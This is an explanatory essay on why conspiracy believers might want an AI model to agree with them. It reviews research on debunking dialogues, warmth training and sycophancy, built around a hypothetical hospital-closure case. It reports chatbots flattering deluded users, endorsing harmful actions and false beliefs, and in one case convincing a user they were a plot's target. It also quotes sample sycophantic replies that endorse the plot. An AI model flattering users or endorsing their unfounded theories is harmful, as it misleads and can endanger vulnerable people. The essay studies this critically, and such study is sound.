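The last row matters most for the wish for certainty. After the Kirk dialogues, people believed less in their own theory and trusted the official explanation more, so they may have replaced one explanation with another. After the Trump dialogues, belief in the theory fell by almost as much, but trust in the official explanation did not clearly rise. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest this was because there was no clear official explanation. Those participants seem to have become less sure of a plot without becoming more sure of any other explanation.

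The model's responses in the two cases fit this reading. The researchers had another model classify each sentence by strategy, had human raters check the method, and compared the results with earlier dialogues about classic theories. In the Trump dialogues, the share of sentences that used facts, logic or evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the classic ones, while the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7.2 points higher. The share that appealed to credible sources was 6.2 points higher, and the share that asked questions meant to make the person reflect, such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?", was 5.2 points higher. The Kirk dialogues resembled the classic ones, except that the share of sentences about the harm conspiracy theories do was 7.4 points higher.

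We can't conclude that admitting ignorance lowered belief, because the researchers did not vary the strategies, and the two experiments differed in the victim, the year and the version of Gemini. The model also argued in the Trump dialogues. It could do this without knowing the gunman's motives, since the category for facts and logic includes pointing out that there is no evidence for a plot. Some participants may also have taken "he probably acted alone" as a firm enough answer.

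The fact list is a useful comparison because it gave people accurate information without connecting it to their suspicions. The differences between the figures in the table suggest that reading the list lowered belief in people's own theories by only about one point more than arguing about pets did. If people mainly lacked the basic facts, the list should have lowered belief more. But readers of a list also have to work out what the facts mean, which is perhaps what people who want closure find hardest.

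More people quit the debunking dialogues than the other conditions. In the Trump experiment, 32 left during the dialogue, compared with 3 during the unrelated chat and none during the fact list. Those who left may have been the ones who found the challenge hardest to bear. The researchers counted dropouts as having unchanged beliefs. Even under worst-case assumptions about who left, belief in people's own theories still fell compared with the unrelated chat. The Trump results compared with the fact list might not hold under those assumptions, but all the significant Kirk results do.

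The participants were also less committed than those in the earlier studies of classic theories. The researchers included people whose answers a model had classed only as "maybe" conspiratorial, and in the Trump experiment this group gave the claim of a cover-up an average rating of 48.5. A week after the event, many of them may not have settled on an explanation yet. But in the Kirk experiment belief fell somewhat more among the stronger believers, and in the Trump experiment initial belief made no clear difference to how much belief fell. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that certainty, once reached, resists all argument.

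### Did people look for another answer?

A person whose question has been left open might adopt the next conspiracy theory that comes along. Costello, Rabb and colleagues were able to check this twice. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a second gunman was found hiding on his property, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about it. Those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of the other participants (an odds ratio of 0.52) of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. If half of the others thought so, about a third of the dialogue group would.

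The Kirk follow-up was less encouraging. Researchers asked 872 returning believers about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, and the debunking dialogue had made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about it (−0.5 points, 95% interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower than in the comparison groups, but after the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also estimated that 12% of the change in a person's beliefs about Kirk was still visible in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in their beliefs about other theories. These estimates are correlations, and the researchers call them only suggestive.

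So it is uncertain whether debunking one theory protects people against the next. But an unmet wish for certainty should have made the debunked groups more receptive to new theories, and neither follow-up found that. The church result is consistent with an increase of at most a couple of points. The follow-ups asked only about belief, so they can't show whether anyone felt better or worse for not knowing.

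### An answer that stays open

In the hospital conversation, an assistant replying in the spirit of the Trump dialogues might say, "The accounts show ten years of losses, and the land registry shows that a developer bought the neighboring plot in June. I don't know whether the owners told him about the closure beforehand, or what they discussed with state officials. You could request the officials' letters and meeting notes. If the land comes up in them before June, your suspicion gets much stronger, but if only the losses come up, there's little left to support it."

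This reply gives the resident less than he asked for, but it specifies what is uncertain and what would settle it, which even someone who hates uncertainty may find tolerable. It also commits him in advance to a result that would count against his theory. He could still say that the officials destroyed the incriminating letters, but he would already have agreed that the letters were a fair test.

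Stating doubt also protects users from the assistant's mistakes. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered. A confident reply about a recent event can be wrong, and a user with a strong need for closure might be the least likely to check it.

An experiment could test whether the open reply satisfies the wish for certainty or frustrates it. Researchers could measure people's need for closure, then give them a firm reply that supports their theory, a firm reply that rejects it, or an open reply like the one above, keeping the facts as similar as possible. Afterwards they would ask people what they believe and how much the question still bothers them. If the need matters, people with more of it should respond more strongly than others to both firm replies and be more bothered by the open one. If only those who got agreement felt relieved, they probably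 wanted to be right.

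## Does agreement restore a sense of control and safety?

Besides wanting an answer, the hospital resident may be frightened. The nearest emergency room is an hour away, and nobody asked him before closing the old one. An assistant that agrees with his theory tells him that powerful people harmed his town on purpose and got away with it. A well-known theory in psychology suggests that hearing this might make someone feel safer, odd as that seems.

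### An enemy instead of an accident

According to compensatory control theory, people want the world to be orderly. Gligorić and colleagues explain that people who lack control themselves compensate by attributing more of it to outside agents, such as God or the government. Conspirators could fill the same role, which would explain why a plot might frighten some people less than an accident. Albath and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people exaggerate the influence of their enemies when they feel less in control.

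Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, doubt that people who feel a lack of control would turn to conspiracy theories except as a last resort. They argue that conspirators mean harm, unlike the God or government that people usually rely on. A conspiracy theory also implies that familiar institutions are a sham, which should make the world seem less orderly. And people who want order can find it in religion, science or a belief in progress, without the stigma of a conspiracy theory.

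### Six small experiments

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from Whitson and Galinsky's *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008). They predicted that people who lacked control would see patterns that weren't there, such as pictures in visual noise, lucky rituals and conspiracies. Two of their six experiments measured whether people saw conspiracies.

In one of these studies, 25 people recalled a threatening experience in which they either had control or had none. They then read ambiguous stories in which several people might have coordinated to bring about an outcome, and rated how connected those people's behavior was to the outcome. The average rating was 4.42 among people who had recalled lacking control and 3.50 among the others. Everyone had recalled a threat, so threat alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

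The other experiment had about 50 participants in three groups. Two groups recalled a time when they lacked control, then answered questions about a value, which was important to them in one group and unimportant in the other. The third group recalled nothing. People who had thought about an important value rated the likelihood of conspiracies at 4.18 on average, about the same as the third group (4.20), while people who had thought about an unimportant one averaged 4.76. If this result is right, thinking about an important value can cancel the effect of feeling powerless without restoring control or mentioning a conspiracy.

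The samples were very small, and the stories were very different from most conspiracy theories. One was about a possible link between an increase in e-mails and a missed promotion. The p-values are also a warning sign. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if control made no difference, and psychologists usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. When experiments have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, more than half of their p-values should fall below 0.01. The ten main comparisons in these six experiments gave values between 0.02 and 0.09. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged the small samples but argued that the consistent results made up for them. That consistency is less reassuring because almost every result only just reaches significance.

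### Larger experiments find little

Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt ran six online experiments and analyzed answers from about 1,700 people. In the first, participants wrote about a time when they had no control, a time when they had complete control, or their dinner the night before. Those who wrote about having no control felt less in control than those who wrote about dinner. But they agreed slightly less with general conspiratorial claims (3.66 against 3.99 on a seven-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance.

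Another experiment tested whether people who feel they lack control are drawn to theories with an enemy in charge. It paired theories in which somebody exerts control, such as governments controlling the weather to help certain industries, with equally believable theories in which nobody does, such as a secret alien base in Antarctica. People who had recalled lacking control did not favor the theories with a controller. A further experiment tested whether powerless people turn to conspiracy theories only when they can't rely on the government. Participants read about either a competent or a bungled government response to a hurricane, and which one they read made no difference. Stojanov and colleagues pooled five of the experiments, leaving out one in which the writing task had not clearly lowered people's sense of control, and estimated an effect of −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval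 −0.20 to 0.13).

*Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 45 results from 23 studies, including these. The average effect of threatening people's sense of control on conspiracy belief was 0.05 standard deviations in size and not statistically significant. That would be about one point on a 100-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 25. The result did not depend on how researchers threatened control or on who took part. But the predicted effect was more likely to appear when researchers asked about specific conspiracy theories, like the resident's, than when they asked about general claims.

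Other attempts to find compensation of this kind have gone much the same way:

- *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reports seven experiments, one of them on conspiracy beliefs. None found an effect of threatening people's control, and a reanalysis of earlier studies found strong signs that journals had favored positive results.
- Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated a well-known experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a catalog of replications, records the attempt as a failure, because threatening people's control did not increase belief in a controlling God.
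- *Experimental manipulation of uncanny feeling does not increase adherence to conspiracy theories* (2023) tested a related idea, that people turn to conspiracy theories after an unsettling experience. Six studies produced no robust evidence for it.

The early positive findings may have been partly luck. Stojanov and colleagues calculated that if the true effect were of average size for psychology, three of the early studies that reported an effect would each have had a 17% to 22% chance of detecting it. Two larger studies that found no effect would have had chances of 52% and 88%.

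Still, remembering an afternoon when everything went wrong is very different from losing the local hospital. *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2022) studied people who had actually lost control of something. After a referendum, people on the losing side believed more in conspiracies. After tornadoes, victims believed more in conspiracy theories about the weather, and changes in how much control people felt predicted changes in those beliefs. People weren't randomly assigned to these events, and tornado victims have other reasons to think about who might control the weather, but these cases are much closer to the resident's than a writing task is.

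The correlation between feeling powerless and believing conspiracy theories is fairly well established, and a real loss may well make people more likely to believe a theory about that loss. Experiments have mostly failed to show that a passing feeling of powerlessness pushes people towards conspiracy theories in general. Even the successful ones varied control and then measured belief, so they couldn't show that believing restores a sense of control.

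### Three things to offer a frightened person

An assistant talking to a frightened user can offer comfort, a culprit or something to do. These are easy to confuse because one reply can contain them all. Suppose that the resident writes late one evening that he can't sleep for thinking about the closure. One possible reply is:

"Of course you can't sleep. The owners and the state worked this out between them, and they were counting on nobody in your town noticing. The official who signed the order still has his job, so you have to ask what they're planning next."

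Another is:

"An hour is a long way to go in an emergency, and I imagine you're worried. I can't tell from what you've described whether the owners had a deal with the state. But you can find out tomorrow where an ambulance would take you now and how long the trip would be. It could help to keep that written down by the phone. Then, if you like, I'll help you ask the state health department for the public records of the closure, including the owners' application and any letters about it."

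Both replies offer comfort by treating his fear as reasonable. The first then names culprits and leaves him nothing to do except worry about what they will do next, while the second gives him two tasks and takes no position on whether the plot is real.

### Comfort, and what happened to warmer models

The second reply shows that comfort doesn't require agreement. But training a model to be comforting can make it more likely to agree with users, as Ibrahim and colleagues found in their study of warmth, published in *Nature* in April 2026.

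The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to write like a person's "closest and most supportive friend", validating feelings, offering reassurance and using "we", while keeping every fact the same. The researchers then trained five models on the new replies, and human raters confirmed that the models sounded warmer.

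The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. Another model graded the replies, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human judgments.

| Test | Number of questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
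| Trivia | 500 | 4.9 |

The rise on the conspiracy test amounts to about seven more wrong answers per model, but it was the largest relative increase because the original models made few errors on this test. Not every question was clearly about a conspiracy theory. One asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, which is more of a false rumor. Others fit better, such as whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, a warm model might begin its answer to that question with "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together."

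The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings or situation to each question. Without that sentence, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 points across the four tests. When the user said they were sad, the increase was 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for the model, the increase was only 5.2 points. In the study's example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

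That example is uncomfortably close to the resident's late-night message. But the figure for sadness is an average over all four tests, so it doesn't show how much sadness mattered for conspiracy theories. The study did not test fear. Its models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use training methods that balance warmth and accuracy better. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

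The study also can't show whether warm replies relieve fear, because no real users received them. The researchers wrote the sad sentences themselves and scored each answer for correctness, so a warm, wrong answer would get the same score whether it soothed a real person or made things worse. The rewritten replies used for training were supposed to be kind without changing any facts, so a written reply can be both kind and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, though it isn't yet known how well that would work.

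The bunking experiments don't show whether an assistant brings relief, because their main result is about belief. One participant grew alarmed during a conversation about chemicals sprayed from aircraft, and seems to have become more convinced of a plot at the same time.

### Does naming a culprit calm people?

Douglas and colleagues suggest that conspiracy theories may seem to offer safety in the same way that spotting a cheat does, because people can do you less harm once you know not to trust them. This makes sense for a dishonest neighbor, but less so for the owners of a hospital chain and a state government, whom the resident can neither avoid nor punish.

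Most of the evidence suggests that naming a culprit alarms people. In experiments that Douglas and colleagues review, people who read conspiracy theories felt less in control and became less willing to vote or take part in party politics. If naming a culprit has the same effect on the resident, he may give up on the ordinary ways of influencing what happens to his town. The longitudinal studies of anxiety also don't suggest that believers grow calmer over time.

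Unlike those readers, the resident already suspects the owners, so hearing the idea from an assistant may frighten him less than it would frighten someone new to it. He may even be relieved that somebody believes him. But that relief would come from not being alone in his suspicion, and an assistant could provide some of it by taking his reasons seriously without endorsing them.

People may also be drawn to someone who names a culprit, even if it doesn't make them feel safer. PsyPost's *Study reveals reduced sense of control boosts support for leaders* describes research in which people with a low sense of control gave more support to leaders who blame events on hidden actors with secret goals. An assistant that blames the owners might gain the resident's trust in a similar way, and he could come back every night without feeling less frightened.

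Of the three offers, a culprit is the hardest to provide without agreeing, because a conspiracy theory is largely a claim about who is to blame. But an assistant can say who was responsible for a decision without accusing them of plotting. In the hospital's case, the owners applied to close it and the state approved. Those facts may be enough if the resident needs somebody to be angry with or to write to.

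### Something to do

An assistant can give practical help without agreeing. The resident can find out about ambulances, and the records request is useful to him, whether or not there was a plot.

A little evidence suggests that giving people a sense of control weakens conspiracy beliefs. *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories* (Van Prooijen and Acker, 2015) reports an experiment in which affirming people's sense of control lowered their belief compared with a neutral group. Stojanov and colleagues are skeptical, pointing out that the research asked about misconduct in the building of an Amsterdam metro line, such as councillors taking money from construction companies, which is closer to everyday corruption than to most conspiracy theories. In their own research, participants who wrote about being in complete control felt no more in control afterwards than those who wrote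 about dinner.

That failure may reflect the limits of writing tasks more than the effect of control. A plan for reaching an emergency room changes the resident's situation, which an essay about a past success does not. The plan would plausibly calm him more, and might make the theory less gripping, but the experiments don't establish either effect.

Taking action can be harmful too. An assistant that accepted the theory could also give the resident plenty to do, such as photographing the official's house or warning the neighbors about the next stage of the plan. These tasks might make him feel purposeful for a while, but they only make sense if the plot is real, and they would keep his attention on it.

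Even the records request could backfire. The state may take weeks to reply and may black out names or legal advice, and these redactions can look like proof to someone who already suspects a cover-up. The assistant could reduce this risk by explaining beforehand what agencies commonly withhold and how to appeal.

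## Does praise satisfy the wish to be special?

The hospital resident might also enjoy being the one who worked it out. An assistant can easily encourage that feeling by telling him that few people would have noticed the pattern. If the needs view is right, that compliment alone should make him more confident that the plot is real.

### Knowing what others don't

Psychologists measure the need for uniqueness by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "being distinctive is extremely important to me". People can meet this need with unusual clothes or obscure music. A conspiracy theory is easier to acquire, and it sets believers apart from others because the plot is secret and anyone who knows about it knows something that most people don't. Believers can also look down on the officials and doctors who disagree with them, whom they see as either part of the plot or fooled by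 it.

*The functional role of believing in conspiracy theories*, a thesis by the psychologist Anthony Lantian, argues that people with a strong need for uniqueness are drawn to scarce, hard-to-get things, including inside information about a plot. Lantian and colleagues made the same argument in a 2017 article, *I Know Things They Don't Know!*. The more strongly people believed in conspiracy theories, the more they thought they had scarce information about the events, and people with a stronger need for uniqueness tended to believe more. The most useful result, because it comes from an experiment, is that conspiracy belief rose slightly when the researchers had people reflect on the value of individuality instead of conformity.

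In *Too special to be duped*, Imhoff and Lamberty (2017) also found that people with a stronger need for uniqueness believed more in conspiracy theories, an association they describe as modest. In one of their studies, described in The Psychologist, 238 Americans completed questionnaires on need for uniqueness and conspiracy mentality and said whether they believed each of 99 theories circulating online.

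The wording of the questions may explain part of the association. One statement in the conspiracy mentality questionnaire was that "most people do not see" how far secret plots determine our lives. Anyone who agrees is claiming to see what most people miss, so a person who likes to feel better informed might agree for that reason alone. This objection applies less to the 99 theories.

Imhoff adds on the website Knowing Neurons that people with a strong conspiracy mentality were especially likely to believe the less popular theories, which might mean that they want beliefs that few others share. But the same pattern could appear if people differed only in how much evidence they demand. The least plausible theories would then be the least popular, because only people who accept almost anything would believe them.

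### A theory about smoke detectors

To test the idea, Imhoff and Lamberty invented a conspiracy theory about smoke detectors and told some participants that 81% of people believed it and others that 19% did. Participants with a strong conspiracy mentality supported the theory more when they were told that only a minority believed it.

This result is striking because popularity usually counts in a claim's favor. A flattering assistant creates a similar situation when it says "Few people would have noticed," which compliments the resident but also tells him that his belief is rare.

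However, people who think the public is easily fooled might take wide agreement as a bad sign, and so trust the unpopular version more without wanting to be special. The effect appeared among people with a strong conspiracy mentality, who are the most likely to reason this way. If the wish to be special were responsible, the effect should still depend on people's need for uniqueness after controlling for conspiracy mentality.

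Later surveys have found the correlation again, but it's less clear that need for uniqueness has its own influence. It no longer predicted conspiracy belief when Gligorić and colleagues put it in the same statistical model as narcissism and several thinking styles. PsyPost's *Narcissists’ proneness to conspiracy belief* describes research in which need for uniqueness partly explained why people with grandiose narcissism, the self-admiring kind, believe more in conspiracies. It did not explain the link for vulnerable narcissism, the insecure and easily wounded kind. So the need for uniqueness may matter mainly as part of a high opinion of oneself.

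### Believers who think that most people agree

The main objection comes from *Overconfidently conspiratorial* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand, 2025), which reports eight studies with 4,181 American adults. Believers overestimated how many people agreed with them by more than a factor of four. They thought they were in the majority 93% of the time, but they were in the majority only 12% of the time. In an example from Slashdot's *Conspiracy theorists don’t realize they’re on the fringe*, 8% of participants believed that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was staged, and those believers guessed that 61% of people agreed with them.

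Most of these believers thought their view was common, but people who adopt conspiracy theories because they want a rare belief should at least notice that the belief is rare.

Pennycook and colleagues propose overconfidence as an alternative explanation. They gave people tests of numeracy and perception and asked how well they thought they had done. Believers tended to overestimate their scores, even after the researchers adjusted for actual performance, which matters because people who score badly have more room to overestimate. The relationship also held after the researchers adjusted for analytic thinking, need for uniqueness and narcissism. On this account, the resident trusts his first impression of the land purchases too much and assumes that other sensible people share it.

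The participants came from online survey platforms. PsyPost's *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities* points out that the most isolated and distrustful believers may not take part in university research. Those believers might be more aware of being in a minority, and might value it more. The adjustment for need for uniqueness shows that overconfidence predicts belief among people with similar levels of that need, but both could contribute to belief.

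### Rare, or better informed?

The objection is strong against the idea that believers want a rare belief, but weaker against the idea that they want to be better informed than other people, because someone can feel better informed about a theory that everybody accepts. The resident might assume that most of the town suspects a deal, but that only he has checked the land registry and worked out the dates.

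Lantian's thesis offers some support for this distinction. In three of its studies, people who believed strongly in conspiracy theories thought that they believed them more than others did. This finding and that of Pennycook and colleagues can both be true, because the questions were different. A person can rate his belief in a theory at 95 out of 100 and guess that 61% of the public leans towards it, while imagining that most of those people would rate their belief at only 60 or 70. He would overestimate how many people agree with him and still think that he believes the theory more strongly than most of them do.

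People in general may also overestimate others' conspiracy beliefs. *If they believe, then so shall I* found this in three British samples (111 students, 177 community members and 197 parents). If most people make this mistake, it is weaker evidence of what believers in particular are looking for. But an error as large as the one about Sandy Hook still needs explaining. Someone who badly wanted to stand apart would have a reason to underestimate others' belief instead.

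The smoke-detector experiment suggests that some people like a theory better when they hear that it is rare, while the surveys suggest that believers don't usually think of their theories as rare. Both can be true, since hardly anyone tells a believer what percentage of the public agrees with him, though an assistant might. If the resident has assumed that half the town agrees with him, "few people would have noticed" implies that he is unusual, but also that he has less support than he thought. He might be flattered, or he might wonder for the first time why nobody else sees it.

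Praise can also strengthen belief by making people overconfident, even if they have no wish to be special. Suppose the resident thinks he is right 60% of the time when he spots a suspicious pattern, and he has no other reason to believe in the plot. If the assistant tells him that he is exceptionally perceptive and he raises that estimate to 80%, his belief in the plot should also rise from 60% to 80%, though he has learned nothing new about the hospital.

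"You reason carefully" praises ability without comparing the person to anyone, while "Hardly anyone else has seen this" compares them to others. If praise works by satisfying a need for uniqueness, the second compliment should have more effect, particularly on people with a strong need. If people merely take praise as information about their own judgment, the first should work about as well.

### Telling people they were in the right

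The largest body of experiments on affirmation from assistants is about personal conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as lying about when documents were sent.

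The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model instructed to endorse or criticize their behavior. The table shows the differences between people who received endorsement and those who received criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

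| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Endorsement had a smaller effect in the live chats, where people could draw on their own memories, but one point out of seven is still a lot for a short conversation. In an exploratory analysis of messages that people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

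Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more willing to return to the model and trusted its competence and integrity 6% to 9% more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people get satisfaction from seeing themselves as generous and honorable, and that an endorsing reply lets them do this without having to change anything.

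This is good evidence that people enjoy validation and that it affects their judgment, but weaker evidence about the wish to be special. Being right about a quarrel makes someone a decent person, but everyone else can be decent too. The experiments did not measure whether people felt unusual or better informed. The closest measure comes from experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which people rated themselves further above average after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

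Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral comparison, because people often took replies intended as neutral to be approving. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than endorsement making them surer. So we can't tell how much an endorsing assistant would add to what the resident already thinks.

A friendly tone made no significant difference to whether people felt they were in the right. Neither did believing the reply came from a person rather than an AI, though people trusted the AI less. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its endorsement, and many described the sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

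The same is probably true of praise. A compliment can set someone apart only if not everyone receives it. Assistants can praise very freely, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found with moral reasoning. The compliment would probably lose most of its value if the resident knew that his neighbors were all being told they had unusual insight, but each of them sees only his own conversation.

### Grand claims in the logs of deluded users

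Much more extreme praise appears in chat logs from people who developed delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They listed 28 behaviors and used a Gemini model to look for each one in every message. To check the model's accuracy, three of the researchers judged each message in a small sample.

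The table shows the behaviors most relevant to feeling special. The second column gives each behavior's rate, averaged across the 19 users. The third shows how many of the sampled messages flagged by the model were confirmed by most of the human judges.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that judges confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
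| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed a connection with the user that others lacked | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Said that other people admired the user or would do so | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |

"Grand significance" meant that the chatbot gave the user or the ideas in the conversation historic, cosmic or spiritual importance, not just ordinary compliments. Jared Moore, who led the study, gave Harrison Dupré the examples "you're Einstein" and "that's a million dollar idea". Nine of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories. One came to believe he had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared him to Einstein. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

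The figure of 37.5% is probably much too high. If only 4 in 13 flagged messages really qualified, the true share would be nearer 12%, though with so small a sample it could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The three judges also didn't all agree on any message in the sample as one that gave the user grand significance. Even 12% would be a lot, since about one reply in eight would have treated the user or their ideas as momentous. The figure for praise is more reliable, but it includes reassurance about feelings, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots complimented users on their insight.

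Conversations tended to last longer after the assistant told users they were hugely important. People may have stayed for more because such messages satisfied a wish to feel important. But a user excited about a discovery will probably write more and also draw more extravagant replies, so the pattern doesn't show that the flattery kept anyone talking.

The sample was highly selected. Many users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, some had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They did not compare these logs with those of ordinary users, so we can't tell whether chatbots flattered these people more than they flatter other users. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They also saw sycophancy in the smaller number with GPT-5.

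More importantly, these were delusions, not conspiracy beliefs. Someone who thinks he has invented faster-than-light travel has a belief about himself, and it can't be true unless he is extraordinary. The hospital theory could be true even if the resident were unperceptive. Praise therefore comes closer to supporting the delusion than the conspiracy theory. If the chatbot is right that the inventor is a genius, his invention is a little more likely to be real, but a genius could easily be wrong about the hospital.

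One of the 19 cases shows how the two can merge. A user who had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious and suffering showed it articles and other people's accounts as counterevidence, but the chatbot dismissed them. It then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The user now believed they had discovered a plot and become its target. An assistant would push the resident in the same direction if it told him that officials were watching him because of what he had found out.

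### Praise for the resident's questions

Suppose the resident explains how he compared the dates of the land purchase and the closure. A flattering assistant might reply, "Most people read the announcement and moved on. You went to the land registry and saw what they missed. That takes a rare kind of mind, and it's why the people who planned this never expected someone like you."

The reply takes the plot for granted, so the resident can keep the compliment only by keeping the theory.

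Another assistant might reply: "Checking the purchase date was a good idea, because a buyer who knew about the closure would have had to buy before the announcement. This buyer did, but someone who had only read the hospital's published losses might have done the same. Do you know whether the same developer bought land elsewhere in town that year? Former staff or your neighbors may also have looked into this, and might know things the registry doesn't show."

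This reply praises the question for what the answer could reveal, so the question is still a good one even if the developer turns out to have bought land all over town. It also treats his neighbors as people who may know something, which makes it harder for him to see himself as the only one who sees what is happening. Someone with a strong need for uniqueness might find that disappointing and go back to the first assistant.

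Even careful praise can mislead if the resident takes it as a verdict on his theory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, one reviewer noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's inaccurate claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate the user's conspiracy beliefs. A reader who wants agreement may remember the first line best. The assistant could avoid this by first giving its view of the deal, including how unsure it is, and then explaining what was good about the question.

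## Does agreement feed group pride and belonging?

An assistant could also tell the hospital resident that his town was always better than the places around it and that outsiders resented it, which would appeal to his pride in the group. Or it could agree with his suspicions so that he feels less alone in them, which would appeal to his wish to belong. He might want one without the other.

### Pride that depends on recognition

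Psychologists measure collective narcissism with statements such as "I will never be satisfied until the United States gets the recognition it deserves." A person can also be attached to a group without minding what outsiders think of it. Researchers call this secure attachment and measure it by asking, for example, whether people are glad to be American or feel solidarity with other Americans.

A conspiracy theory can explain an exceptional group's lack of recognition by claiming that jealous outsiders are working to keep it down. Agnieszka Golec de Zavala, a psychologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, told PsyPost (2018) that a plot also reassures collective narcissists, because only an important group would attract one.

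Cichocka, Marchlewska and colleagues tested this in three studies in *They will not control us* (2016). Many people who score high on collective narcissism also say they are glad to belong to their group, so the researchers put both kinds of attachment into the same statistical model to estimate what each predicts when the other is held constant.

In the first study, 96 Polish students read that the world had overlooked Poland's part in the fall of communism, then rated how likely it was that an anti-Polish conspiracy was to blame. Each extra point of collective narcissism (on a scale from 1 to 6) was associated with 1.19 more points of belief in the conspiracy (on a scale from 1 to 7), while each extra point of other positive feeling about Poland was associated with 0.41 fewer points. But most of the students thought the conspiracy unlikely, and the text had raised the same grievance that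 the collective narcissism questionnaire asks about.

The second study was a survey of 223 Polish students in the weeks after Poland's president died in a plane crash in Russia in 2010. Those with more collective narcissism believed more strongly in a Russian plot, even after the researchers adjusted for dislike of Russians and political views. They also felt the nation was under greater threat, which statistically accounted for much of the link. That doesn't show that feeling threatened came first, since anyone who thinks Russia killed the president has good reason to feel threatened.

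In the third and most informative study, the researchers randomly assigned 341 Americans to rate accusations, such as concealing important information from the public, against either foreign governments or their own. Collective narcissism predicted belief in conspiracies by foreign governments (an increase of 0.22 points for each point of narcissism, on a five-point scale) but not by the American government (−0.01). General suspicion alone would not explain this difference, because it should raise belief in both. By the same logic, pride in the town should make the resident readier to blame the owners and the state than his own town council, even when the evidence against them is equal.

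### How strong the link is

*An interpretation of meta-analytical evidence for the link between collective narcissism and conspiracy theories* (Golec de Zavala, Bierwiaczonek and Ciesielski, 2022) pooled results from 33 samples. The average correlation was 0.34, the same as Bowes and colleagues reported, but the correlation varied with the kind of conspiracy theory. The last column of the table converts the correlations into shares of people, as in the earlier comparison of needs.

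| What people believed | Example | Correlation with collective narcissism | Share of high scorers with above-median belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular outside group is plotting | China created COVID-19 to undermine the West | 0.42 | 64% |
| Unnamed powerful people are behind a particular threat | A small group started the pandemic for profit | 0.35 | 61% |
| Conspiracies in general | A few people secretly run the country | 0.17 | 55% |

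Positive feeling about one's group, without the narcissism, did not correlate with conspiracy belief (0.00). So loving the town shouldn't make the resident more likely to believe his theory, unless he also resents how outsiders see it.

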